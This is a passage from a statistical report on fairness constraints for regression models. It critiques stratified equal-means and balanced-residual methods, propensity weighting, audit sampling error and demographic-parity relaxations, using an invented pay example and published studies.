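Balanced residuals fails differently, because of sampling noise. In the invented population, the coefficients 3 and 4 balance the residuals in all five strata because the outcome is exactly linear in the features. A real sample adds noise to each stratum's outcome gap, and five noisy equations in two unknowns almost never have a solution. Keeping only the lowest two strata would not help much. They alone would determine both slopes, and a one-point error in one of their outcome gaps would move the coefficient on experience by about 4.

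This is why Calders and colleagues also offered penalties, according to Zink and Rose's account. A modeller can add the squared gap in each stratum to the error, with a weight λ_k, and solve

(S + λ_1 d_1d_1' + λ_2 d_2d_2' + …)β = c,

where d_k is the feature gap in stratum k and c again lists the covariances between features and outcome. For balanced residuals, the right-hand side gains the terms λ_k D_k d_k, where D_k is the stratum's outcome gap. As long as S has an inverse, these equations have exactly one solution for any number of strata. The penalised row in the table uses a weight of 10 on the average squared gap. It cuts the gaps inside the strata from between 4.4 and 5.4 under OLS to less than 0.9, and it adds 9 to the squared error where the exact constraints add 56.

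### Three ways for strata to fail

Ogura and Takeda describe a dilemma in choosing the number of strata. With too few, people in the same stratum still differ on the explanatory features, so the constraint removes part of the justified gap as well. With too many, the method breaks down in one of three situations:

- **Imbalance:** one group is much smaller, so some strata contain nobody from it and have no gap to compute.
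- **Degeneracy:** the model has few features, so the constraints force every coefficient to zero.
- **Inferred membership:** the explanatory features almost reveal the group, so the strata at either end again contain only one group.

They tested each situation on synthetic data with 2,000 people. In the default setting, with equal groups and 14 features, five to seven strata left about the right gap. When 80% of the people belonged to one group, the method could not use more than three strata, and it removed too much. With only seven features, seven or more strata produced a gap of exactly zero. For the third situation, they moved the groups further apart on the four explanatory features, so that those features could classify about 93% of people correctly instead of 84%. The method again could not use more than three strata.

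### Weighting people instead of sorting them

Their first alternative replaces the strata with weights. A member of A with propensity score z gets a weight of 1/z, and a member of B gets 1/(1 − z). If 80 of the 100 people at some level of experience belong to A, each of the 80 gets a weight of 1.25 and each of the other 20 a weight of 5, so both groups have a total weight of 100 at that level. After weighting, the two groups have the same distribution of experience, and the modeller requires equal weighted means. This is a single linear constraint, so it cannot determine all the slopes of a model with two or more features.

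With weighting, a few unusual people or a slightly wrong score can dominate the constraint, because a member of B with a score of 0.99 counts a hundred times. Ogura and Takeda's second alternative, the doubly robust estimator, adds two helper models that predict the outcome from the explanatory features, one trained on A and the other on B. It averages the difference between their predictions over everyone and uses the weights only to correct the helper models' errors. The estimate approaches the true value in large samples if either the scores or the helper models are right.

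They compared how accurately each method estimates the unexplained gap in the synthetic outcomes. The table gives the squared errors.

| Situation | Plain difference in means | Strata | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | 48.6 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Degeneracy | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Inferred membership | 110.5 | 14.9 | 21.4 | 1.6 |

The strata column is not comparable with the others, because Ogura and Takeda squared the error in each stratum and then averaged. The other methods each give one overall estimate, in which errors can cancel before squaring. This difference can only raise the figure for strata, so we can't conclude from the first two rows that weighting estimates the overall gap better. In the third row, strata have a lower error than weighting even so.

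The doubly robust guarantee also doesn't carry over from these estimates to the fitted model, because the constraint applies to the model's predictions but Ogura and Takeda train the helpers on recorded outcomes. If the propensity scores are right, the helper terms cancel on average and the mismatch is harmless. If the scores are wrong, the helpers need to estimate the average prediction at each level of the explanatory features, which a model of recorded pay does not do. Training linear helpers on the predictions would fix this and keep the constraint linear in the coefficients.

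The results on real data do not show which method is better, because nobody knows how much of each gap is justified. On the crime data, the only regression task, the doubly robust fit had a larger gap but a smaller error than the stratified fit. The weighted fit had both a larger gap and a larger error than the stratified fit. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020) also use propensity scores, but to match people across groups, and they build a penalty for classifiers from the matches.

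### Explained gaps can still be too large

Under all these methods, one variable can still stand in for another or for group membership, and more data cannot fix this. In the pay example, exact weighting equalises average experience and leaves the rating gap of 2, so the constraint is 2β2 = 0. The best model is then 2 + 5x1, the last row of the earlier table. People with the same experience get the same prediction whatever their group, as intended. But a unit of experience is worth 3 points of pay, and its coefficient in the model is 5 because experience also stands in for the rating (0.5) and for group membership (1.5). The gap in predicted pay between the groups is therefore 10, although experience justifies only 6.

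Accepting more explanations makes this worse. If the firm accepts the rating too, comparable people have the same averages on both features, and every group-blind linear model passes. OLS passes with a gap of 12, although the two features justify only 8. Conditions on comparable people therefore limit how a model uses features the firm hasn't accepted, but not how much weight it puts on the accepted ones. A firm that wants the gap of 6 could instead use the group-aware OLS model with the average rating and average group indicator entered for everyone, as in Pope and Sydnor's method. That gives 4 + 3x1, with an average squared error of 58.

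### A mistaken formula for the loss

Ogura and Takeda also state two theorems, that the weighted and the stratified models fit the training data at least as well as plain equal means. Both rest on a lemma about the total squared error under one constraint. Let w list the weight that each person has in the gap, so that w'y is the gap in recorded outcomes. For plain equal means, the weight is 1/n_A for each of the n_A members of A and −1/n_B for each of the n_B members of B. The lemma gives the smallest possible error as

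(w'y)²/|w|².

Any predictions with a gap of zero do have at least this much error. To reach it exactly, however, the residuals must be proportional to w, and a linear model can arrange that for every outcome only if its features can reproduce any list of outcomes, which takes as many independent features as people. The correct expression is

OLS error + (w'Hy)²/(w'Hw),

where H is the matrix that turns the outcomes into OLS predictions. It is the formula from the section on constraints, written as a sum over people. For group-blind equal means in the invented population, the lemma gives 49 per person, and the true figure is 98.

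Without the lemma, neither theorem holds. A counterexample for the weighted model uses the same features with a different outcome, y = x1 − 5x2 + 12a + noise. The recorded gap is 4 and the weighted gap is 2, so the weighted gap lies between zero and the recorded gap, as the theorem requires. Group-blind OLS gives 3x1 − 3x2, which already has equal means, so the plain constraint adds no error. The weighted constraint sets the coefficient on x2 to zero and adds 13.5 to the error.

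The theorem about strata conflicts with Ogura and Takeda's own degenerate case, in which all slopes are zero. That model also satisfies plain equal means, so the best model under plain equal means must fit at least as well. In the pay example, the error is 100 with five strata and 98 with plain equal means, although the theorem's condition holds there too.

Allowing for explanations often reduces accuracy less than requiring plain equal means, since it usually leaves more of the gap in place. In the pay example, the error is 50 instead of 98. But a modeller has to compute the loss of accuracy from the data at hand.

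### Stratified criteria on the Chicago crime data

Zhao and Chen used the two stratified criteria as baselines for their rank-based method and tried two to five strata. Most of the averages they report are inconsistent, because the residual gap does not equal the outcome gap minus the prediction gap (R = D − G). In their income data, for instance, an outcome gap of 0.031 and a prediction gap of −0.697 imply a residual gap of 0.728, but they report −0.028. Of their four real data sets, only the crime data has consistent figures for these two criteria, with a recorded gap of 0.100.

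| Strata | Equal means: G | R | Balanced residuals: G | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.176 | −0.075 | 0.179 | −0.079 |
| 3 | 0.193 | −0.093 | 0.185 | −0.085 |
| 4 | 0.198 | −0.097 | 0.184 | −0.084 |
| 5 | 0.210 | −0.109 | 0.208 | −0.107 |

Both criteria roughly doubled the difference between majority-Black tracts and the others, and using five strata gave worse results than using two. Zhao and Chen count this against the stratified methods, which is only partly fair. Stratified equal means is supposed to leave an explained gap, so a gap above zero is not in itself a failure, but one twice the size of the recorded gap is harder to defend.

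Residuals can be balanced within every stratum but unbalanced overall. Suppose the model overpredicts crime in strata where most tracts are majority-Black and underpredicts it in the others, with the same error for both groups within each stratum. Each stratum's residual gap is zero, but the model overpredicts crime in majority-Black tracts on average. Adding an indicator for each stratum to the model would prevent this, because the residuals would then average zero in every stratum.

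Zhao and Chen attribute the instability to strata that contain only one group. They also mention that their data has 52 weekly records for each tract, and that sorting by propensity score breaks up this structure, which their own method uses.

Their synthetic data show that balanced residuals can separate the groups further in rankings. In one data set, a random member of A had a higher outcome than a random member of B with probability 0.90. In the predictions, stratified equal means lowered this probability to between 0.53 and 0.56, close to an even chance, but stratified balanced residuals raised it to between 0.96 and 1.00. Predictions leave out the noise in the outcomes, so they vary less within each group, and the groups overlap less if the gap between their averages stays the same. The same happens in the invented population if its features and noise are normally distributed, with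 a probability of 0.92 for the outcomes and 0.98 for the predictions 3x1 + 4x2.

### More than two groups

With several groups, a modeller can compare each group's average with that of a reference group or compare all pairs. The choice makes no difference for exact constraints. Four groups have three gaps from a reference group and six between pairs, but three equations are enough to make all four averages equal. The number of equations, which is one less than the number of groups, still has to be smaller than the number of slopes. Strata multiply the number of equations, so four groups in five strata need 15.

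The choice does matter when some difference is allowed. If every group may differ from the reference group by up to 3 points, two other groups can differ from each other by as much as 6. Fairlearn, an open-source Python package, instead compares each group with the overall average. According to its documentation, two groups can still be up to twice the stated bound apart.

The choice of which groups to compare also matters for penalties. Suppose three groups have average predictions of 10, 7 and 4. The squared gaps add up to 18 if the middle group is the reference, 45 if the first group is, and 54 over all pairs. With the same λ, the penalty pushes the averages together much more strongly in the last two cases.

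When groups overlap, balancing the residuals for each group can leave their intersections unbalanced. Suppose a workforce consists of equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, with average residuals of 2, −2, −2 and 2. The residuals balance by race and by sex, yet the model underpredicts pay for Black women by 2 points on average. Treating each combination as a separate group solves this, but ten yes-or-no characteristics would again create 1,024 groups, most of them tiny.

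Balancing even a small group can add a lot of error to a group-blind model, because the slopes have to change for everybody. If A made up only 1% of the invented population, requiring equal means would add 1.9 to the average squared error of a group-aware model but 9.6 to that of a group-blind one.

### Three groups in a study of kidney disease

Nakamoto and colleagues give each group its own penalty weight λ_g and multiply it by the group's size. Their appendix includes a version for numerical outcomes that penalises the difference in average residuals, but they tested only yes-or-no outcomes. Their main model, a classifier, predicts which patients with chronic kidney disease will progress within a year to end-stage disease, which requires dialysis or a transplant.

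The data came from the records of American primary care practices. The study followed 67,397 patients aged 35 or over who had high blood pressure and at least two recorded diagnoses of chronic kidney disease. Of these patients, 2,804 reached the end stage of the disease in 2019. The predictors included age, sex, blood pressure and kidney function in the two years before, but not race or ethnicity. The model flags a patient if the estimated probability of reaching the end stage is at least 15%.

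Nakamoto and colleagues compare Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients with white patients. They measure unfairness as the difference in sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags. During fitting, they use estimated probabilities instead of flags. In effect, the penalty rewards flagging a true case in any of the three groups and penalizes flagging one among white patients. The rewards add up for patients who belong to two groups. Because the penalty takes this form, standard software can fit the model by weighting each patient.

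The random search for the three penalty weights combined the groups' gaps into a score in three ways: an average weighted by group size, an average with equal weights, and the largest gap. With ten settings for the importance of fairness, this gave 30 scores, which selected only six different models.

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Gap, Black | Gap, Asian | Gap, Hispanic non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
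| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Either average, low weight on fairness | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Largest gap, high weight on fairness | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Nakamoto and colleagues prefer the model in the second row and report that it reduced average unfairness by 78% with no appreciable loss of fit. Their average weights groups by size, and Asian patients make up only 12% of the three groups combined. The equally weighted average fell by about half, based on the rounded figures in the table. The largest gap fell by only a fifth, and the group with by far the worst sensitivity gained the least.

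The model in the third row closes the gap for Asian patients but widens the other two. No choice of group weights can determine whether this is an improvement, because that depends on whose missed diagnoses matter most.

The evidence on Asian patients is also limited. Roughly 100 of the 1,427 (about 7%) developed the disease, so the fall from 0.24 to 0.19 corresponds to about five patients. Accuracy is not very informative either, because a model that flagged nobody would miss every case and still score 0.96, slightly more than any model in the table. Of the five comparison models from Fairlearn, two missed most cases, with sensitivities of 0.15 and 0.13, and the other three flagged so many healthy patients that their accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.32.

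In simulations with three overlapping groups, Nakamoto and colleagues found that reducing unfairness lowered accuracy more when the groups were small. When the groups made up 20% to 37% of the population, a moderate weight on fairness lowered average unfairness by 8 percentage points and accuracy by 3. When they made up only 2% or 3%, lowering unfairness by 7 points also lowered accuracy by 7. This is likely because, as in the invented population, the models leave out the group and have to alter everyone's predictions to help a few.

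## Do matched averages in the training data make predictions fair for new people?

A constraint on group averages holds exactly only for the people in the training data. It may not hold for new people, because their averages can differ by chance from those in the training sample. More data reduces this problem. But even when the averages match, the predictions within the two groups can be distributed very differently, and more data doesn't change that.

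### How far the gaps drift by chance

Suppose an auditor draws 100 new people from each group in the invented population and applies the equal-means model, 7 + x1 − x2, without refitting it. Within each group, the predictions have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the average over 100 people has a variance of 0.02, and the difference between the two groups' averages has a variance of 0.04. The standard error, which measures how far a sample's gap typically falls from the true gap, is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2. About 95% of such samples would have a prediction gap between −0.4 and 0.4.

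The residual gap is much noisier because it includes the outcomes. Under the balanced-residuals model, 4.5x1 + 2.5x2, residuals vary within each group as −1.5x1 − 1.5x2 plus the noise, so their variance is 2.25 + 2.25 + 41 = 45.5.

| | Variance within each group | Standard error, 100 per group | People per group for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap, equal-means model | 2 | 0.2 | 400 |
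| Residual gap, balanced-residuals model | 45.5 | 0.95 | 9,100 |

A perfectly balanced model will therefore often show a residual gap of 1 or more in a sample of this size. An auditor can also miss a real gap. Group-blind OLS has a true residual gap of 2, but an auditor with 100 people per group would find it statistically significant at the 5% level only about 58% of the time. A rule that accepts any model whose gap is "not significant" therefore rewards firms for using small samples. It is safer to compute a confidence interval for the gap and accept the model only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

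The training sample also adds error. Fitting under a constraint makes the gap zero in that sample, so the model's true gap is roughly the sample's chance error with the sign reversed. With 100 people per group in training, the true prediction gap is typically about 0.2 from zero and the true residual gap about 0.95. On a new sample of the same size, the chance errors of both samples combine, and the typical distances from zero grow to 0.28 for the prediction gap and 1.35 for the residual gap.

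The gaps are hardest to estimate precisely when one group is small. If the auditor has only 20 members of A, the standard error of the residual gap is at least 1.5, even with a million members of B. Another reason the prediction gap is easier to check is that it requires no outcomes. A lender can compute it for this month's applicants, but must wait until they repay or default to compute the residual gap.

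Cross-validation can make the gaps look steadier than they are. If one fold has a large gap, the other folds together have a smaller one than the full sample, and the errors nearly cancel in the average over all folds. The average held-out gap is then close to zero however noisy each fold is, which may partly explain why Zink and Rose's average gap was only about $50. The spread between folds is more informative than the average.

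These results assume that the new people come from the same population. If the gap in experience (x1) later halves from 2 to 1, the group-blind equal-means model has a prediction gap of 1 − 2 = −1, in favour of B. The group-aware model, 7 + 3x1 + x2 − 8a, has a wider gap of 3 + 2 − 8 = −3, because it still deducts 8 points from A's predictions when the difference to offset is now only 5.

### Confidence intervals when the gap is itself an estimate

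Chance differences between the groups also affect the coefficients, because the fit uses the feature gap d in the sample. Suppose a sample of 100 people per group matches the population exactly, except that the gap in x1 is 2.14 instead of 2, which is one standard error too high. The best coefficients under equal means then change from (1, −1) to (0.90, −0.96).

The usual formula for a confidence interval misses this, because it treats the penalty as known. Shi and colleagues derive a correction for their streaming method. Each new record updates both the coefficients and a running estimate of the group differences, and that estimate enters every later step. Early records are therefore used again and again. The corrected variance has two extra terms:

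- One reflects the error in the estimated group differences. It grows with λ², and the repeated use of each record doubles it.
- The other arises because the same record supplies both the prediction error and the group difference. It can widen or narrow the interval.

A modeller who computes the gaps once from the whole data set has the same problem, but without the doubling. Refitting the model on many resamples of the data and recomputing the gaps each time should also capture the extra uncertainty.

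The correction can be large. If the true variance of a coefficient is twice what the usual formula gives, an interval meant to cover the right value 95% of the time does so only about 83% of the time. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, with 200 streams of 300,000 records for each setting, ordinary intervals covered the target less often as λ rose. For linear regression with ten features, the corrected intervals covered it between 94.0% and 95.6% of the time. With two groups, the corrected intervals were about twice as long at λ = 4 as with no penalty.

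These intervals are for the penalised coefficients, so a narrow one means that the coefficient under the fairness rule is estimated precisely. It doesn't show how precisely the OLS coefficient is estimated.

Shi and colleagues also fitted penalised regressions to US wages, with the logarithm of hourly pay as the outcome. The data covered White employees aged 18 to 65 who worked at least 30 hours a week, in six separate periods from 1980 to 2011–2015. The predictors included gender, age band, education and region. One set of fits penalised the gap between women and men, and another penalised the differences among four age groups.

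| Penalised gap | λ | Reduction in gap | Rise in average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4 | 66.1% | 2.75% |
| Gender | 20 | 90.7% | 5.18% |
| Age, largest minus smallest | 4 | 47.5% | 2.85% |
| Age, largest minus smallest | 20 | 81.7% | 8.28% |

The gender results follow the square law from earlier in the report almost exactly: (66.1/90.7)² is 0.53, and so is 2.75/5.18.

At λ = 4 the gender gap fell by 65.4% to 66.6% in every period, which Shi and colleagues describe as a stable response. When gender is itself a predictor, the earlier formulas imply that their penalty leaves a fraction 1/(1 + 2p(1 − p)λ) of the gap, where p is the share of women. The response is stable because this fraction depends only on λ and p, not on wages. At λ = 4 the reduction is 66.7% if women are half the workforce and 65.4% if they are 38% of it.

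The loss of accuracy does depend on wages. At the same λ, the increase in squared error was 8.40% in 1980 and 1.25% in 2011–2015, which implies that the gender gap shrank by more than half relative to the variation in pay that the model didn't explain. The coefficient on being female changed more than any other in all six periods, and its sign reversed between λ = 1 and λ = 4. As in the invented population, the group's coefficient offsets differences that come in through the other predictors.

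### Estimation error can favour one group

A model estimated from limited data predicts worse than the best possible one, but the effect can differ between the two groups. Suppose chance makes the intercept of the group-blind OLS model 0.3 too high. The average residual falls from 1 to 0.7 in A and from −1 to −1.3 in B. The average squared error rises by 0.09 overall, but it rises by 0.69 in B and falls by 0.51 in A.

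Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study this effect for a linear model used for two groups whose true coefficients differ. They measure unfairness by the difference between the groups' average squared errors, so their results do not carry over directly to equal means or balanced residuals. A planner chooses how much weight to give each group's error, then fits one model. Fallah and colleagues show that even the estimator with the smallest worst-case loss can spread that loss very unevenly, so the planner may not get the balance between the groups that she chose.

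They also work out whom to sample, and the answer depends on what the planner already knows:

- If she knows how the features vary and correlate in each group, as a lender might from its full pool of applicants, she should sample more from groups that have a larger weight, noisier outcomes or features that matter more to the combined error.
- If she has to estimate this as well, a further error appears that grows with the difference between the groups' coefficients. When that difference is large, she should collect similar numbers from both groups, even if she cares more about one of them.

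Fallah and colleagues insist that a group's share of the sample and its weight in the objective are separate choices. The distinction also matters for balanced residuals. To measure the residual gap with a fixed budget, an auditor should sample equal numbers from two groups with equally variable residuals, even if one group is a tenth of the population. But fitting OLS to that sample without reweighting treats the minority as half the population, which changes the coefficients.

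### What equal averages can hide

Two groups whose predicted scores both average 50 meet the equal-means criterion, even if the standard deviation is 5 in one group and 15 in the other. If the scores are normally distributed and a firm promotes everyone above 65, it promotes about 0.1% of the first group and 16% of the second. The rates would be equal only with a cutoff of 50. If the groups are the same size, 99% of the promotions go to the second group. If the firm also dismissed everyone below 35, nearly all of those dismissed would come from the second group too.

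The running example avoids this problem because its features vary equally in both groups. If they are normally distributed, the model 7 + x1 − x2 gives A and B the same distribution of predictions. If, for example, the two features instead had a correlation of 0.8 in A and none in B, the predictions would still average 7 in both groups, but their standard deviation would be 0.63 in A and 1.41 in B.

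Average residuals can also hide errors within a group. In the balanced-residuals model, 4.5x1 + 2.5x2, a member of A with x1 = x2 = 1 gets a prediction of 7, which is 3 too low on average. A member of A with x1 = x2 = 3 gets 21, which is 3 too high on average. These errors cancel over the whole group, so R is zero, but an insurer paid by this formula would profit by attracting members of the second kind and avoiding members of the first.

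The same caution applies to yes-or-no decisions. Shi and colleagues penalise differences in groups' average scores because the share of people above a cutoff is hard to optimise directly. They warn that bringing average scores closer may not bring those shares closer, though it did in their test on census incomes. The gap between the shares of women and men predicted to earn over $50,000 fell by 41%, while the accuracy of logistic regression fell by 1.2 percentage points.

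### Splitting unfairness into means and spreads

Tierny and colleagues measure both kinds of difference with one number. They ask how far, in average squared distance, the groups' predictions would have to move to reach a common distribution. For two groups with normally distributed predictions, the answer is

p(1 − p) × [G² + (σ_A − σ_B)²],

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the predictions in each group. The first term is the difference in means, and equal means removes it. The second is the difference in spread. For the groups with standard deviations of 5 and 15, the total is (0 + 10²)/4 = 25 if they are equally large. Two groups with the same spread and averages 10 points apart would have the same total.

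In a linear model, the part due to means splits further. These are the pieces for the group-aware OLS fit to the invented population, 3x1 + x2 + 6a.

| Source | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: the coefficient on the group indicator | 6²/4 | 9 |
| Indirect: group differences in average features | 8²/4 | 16 |
| Interaction of the two | 2 × 6 × 8/4 | 24 |
| Structural: differences in spread | 0 | 0 |
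| Total | 14²/4 | 49 |

The interaction is the largest piece, so asking what percentage of the unfairness is direct makes little sense. Setting the group's coefficient to zero also removes the interaction, so it eliminates 33 of the 49, far more than the 9 in the first row.

Tierny and colleagues then assume normally distributed features and derive the most accurate linear prediction rule that gives the groups identical distributions of predictions. The rule subtracts the group's average prediction from a person's OLS prediction and divides by the standard deviation of the group's predictions. It then multiplies the result by the average of the groups' standard deviations and adds the overall average prediction. People keep their rank within their own group. In the example with scores, a 55 in the narrow group and a 65 in the wide group are each one standard deviation above their group's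 average, so both become 60.

The rule depends on each person's group because it gives each group its own intercept, although Tierny and colleagues describe it as setting the coefficient on the sensitive attribute to zero. In the invented population, the rule is the group-aware equal-means model, with intercepts of −1 for A and 7 for B, and so a deduction of 8 points for A.

Tests of the method covered crime rates, law students' grades and the blood pressure of intensive-care patients. The table gives the largest difference between groups, across all possible cutoffs, in the share of predictions below the cutoff.

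| Model | Crime | Law school | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with the group | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Linear model without the group | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Earlier method of Fukuchi and Sakuma | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Tierny and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The third row comes closest to a test of matched averages. Fukuchi and Sakuma's rule equalises the groups' average predictions, but it equalises their spreads only if the features are uncorrelated and vary equally everywhere. On all three data sets, it left a larger difference between the groups than the rule that corrects both averages and spreads. But it also fits separate slopes for each group, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spread.

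Some of the remaining difference in the last row is probably due to chance. If a quarter of the 1,994 communities in the crime data were used for testing, as in the synthetic experiments, each group had about 250 test communities. Two samples of that size from the same distribution would differ by about 0.08 at some cutoff.

The typical error (the root of the average squared error) rose from 0.15 to 0.19 on crime and barely changed on the other two. Tierny and colleagues' preferred measure of fit understates how much accuracy is lost to fairness. They calculate R² within each group from the variance of the residuals and then average the results, so an error that is the same for every member of a group doesn't lower the measure. In the invented population, requiring equal means leaves this measure at 0.20 for group-aware OLS but lowers the ordinary R² from 0.59 to 0.10.

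### Matching the whole distribution

Demographic parity is a stronger criterion that rules out differences in spread as well as in means. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) made an early attempt to impose it on regression models of any type, and called the conditions of Calders and colleagues a "more limited form of independence". Agarwal and colleagues require the same share of each group to score above every possible cutoff. A firm can therefore choose or change its cutoff later and still select equal shares.

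There are infinitely many possible cutoffs, so Agarwal and colleagues round the predictions to a grid and turn the task into many yes-or-no classifications, one for each grid cutoff. The resulting predictor chooses at random among several models, so two identical people can get different predictions.

They also allow some slack, which is the most that a group's share above any cutoff can differ from the whole population's share. The slack has to be small to be useful. In the example with standard deviations of 5 and 15, if the groups are equally large, that difference never exceeds 0.12. A slack of 0.13 therefore allows the predictions even though one group is over a hundred times as likely as the other to score above 65.

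To limit prediction errors, Agarwal and colleagues propose bounded group loss, which caps the average loss in each group. With squared error, positive and negative errors can't cancel, so a group with large errors can exceed the cap even when its residuals are balanced. The losses don't have to be equal, so predictions for one group needn't be made worse to match another's. If no model can get a group's loss under the cap, they advise collecting more data on that group or finding better features.

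### Looser versions of demographic parity

Full parity can reduce accuracy substantially, and several papers from 2026 relax it. Wang and colleagues compare the two groups' predictions percentile by percentile and limit the differences. The limit's effect depends on how it adds up the differences. In the example with scores, the groups agree at the median and differ more towards the extremes. The table shows three rules for two groups of equal size.

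| Rule | Gap at 75th percentile | At 97.5th | At 99.9th | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6.7 | 19.6 | 30.9 | 0 |
| Halve the average absolute gap | 1.8 | 14.7 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| Halve the root-mean-square gap | 3.4 | 9.8 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| Allow at most 5 points at any percentile | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| Full parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |

The first kind of limit subtracts the same amount from every gap, down to zero, so it loses little accuracy but leaves the top of the distribution nearly as unequal as before. The second shrinks all gaps by the same proportion. The third cuts only the large gaps. A firm that uses the scores to pick a few top candidates needs the third kind. A limit on the average gap could produce a reassuring figure while changing almost nothing about whom the firm picks.

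Wang and colleagues applied the first two kinds of limit to a model of personal income for 207,019 Californians in 2018. The model used sex but not race as a predictor. They adjusted its predictions for White and non-White adults on one part of the data and tested them on another. Requiring full parity removed more than 90% of the gap among new people and lowered R² by 0.0078, from about 0.58. This small loss is consistent with the earlier formulas, because the gap was small compared with the variation in incomes.

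With three groups, full parity carried over less well to new data. The adjustment made the largest gap exactly zero in the data used to fit it. On new data, the largest gap in root-mean-square terms fell by 71%, from 0.279 to 0.082. That gap was always between Black and Asian adults, so an audit that compared each group only with White adults, who made up about three quarters of the sample used for the adjustment, would have missed it.

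Charpentier and colleagues require parity only at a few chosen cutoffs or percentiles, arguing that rules are often written this way. British and European pay-reporting rules, for example, require medians and quartiles. The disparities this check can find depend on the points chosen. The two groups of scores pass at a cutoff of 50, since half of each lies below it, but fail at the lower quartile, which is 46.6 in one group and 39.9 in the other. Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen points can hide disparities elsewhere, and recommend testing alternatives and publishing the choice.

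Their guarantee for new people depends on the number of people used for the adjustment, N, but not on the quality of the original model, and the adjustment doesn't require these people's outcomes. The expected violation is at most a constant times √(1/N) + K²/N, where K is the number of distinct values a prediction can take. This bound can require a lot of data to be useful. Their default K is 201, and they set aside about 400 communities for the adjustment in the crime data, so K²/N is about 100. The violation is a difference between two shares and can never exceed 1, so the guarantee is uninformative at that size, though the method may still work well.

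### Parity when the model cannot use the group

These adjustments all use a person's group to change the prediction, so they fail the twin test. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, cover the case where the group is unknown at prediction time. They find that guessing each person's group and applying that group's correction generally fails. In their illustration, it left the original gap in place.

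Their solution uses how strongly a person's features indicate one group over the other. It keeps the original prediction for people whose features are equally common in both groups, and it penalizes changes to a prediction less the more clearly the features indicate one group. The linear equal-means model already behaves much like this. In the invented population, its predictions differ from those of group-blind OLS by 3(x1 + x2 − 2) points. The difference is zero when x1 + x2 = 2, halfway between the groups, and grows in size as the features become more typical of A or of B.

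Generali Lince and colleagues use a penalty instead of a limit and compare two forms of it. Both forms pair people across the groups, and they are easiest to follow when the model takes group membership as an input and the groups are the same size.

The first form penalizes the squared difference between the two predictions in each pair. This shrinks every difference to 1/(1 + 4λ) of its original size, so λ = 1/4 halves it. The squared penalty on the mean gap produced the same factor in a group-aware regression.

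The second form adds a fixed penalty, λ, for each pair whose predictions differ. With λ = 25, two people whose predictions are 8 points apart both get the midpoint, because this adds 8²/4 = 16 to the squared error, which is less than the penalty. For a pair 12 points apart, the midpoint would add 36, so both people keep their original predictions. This version therefore gives full parity to part of the population and leaves the widest differences unchanged. Raising λ equalizes predictions for more pairs but doesn't narrow the differences between the rest.
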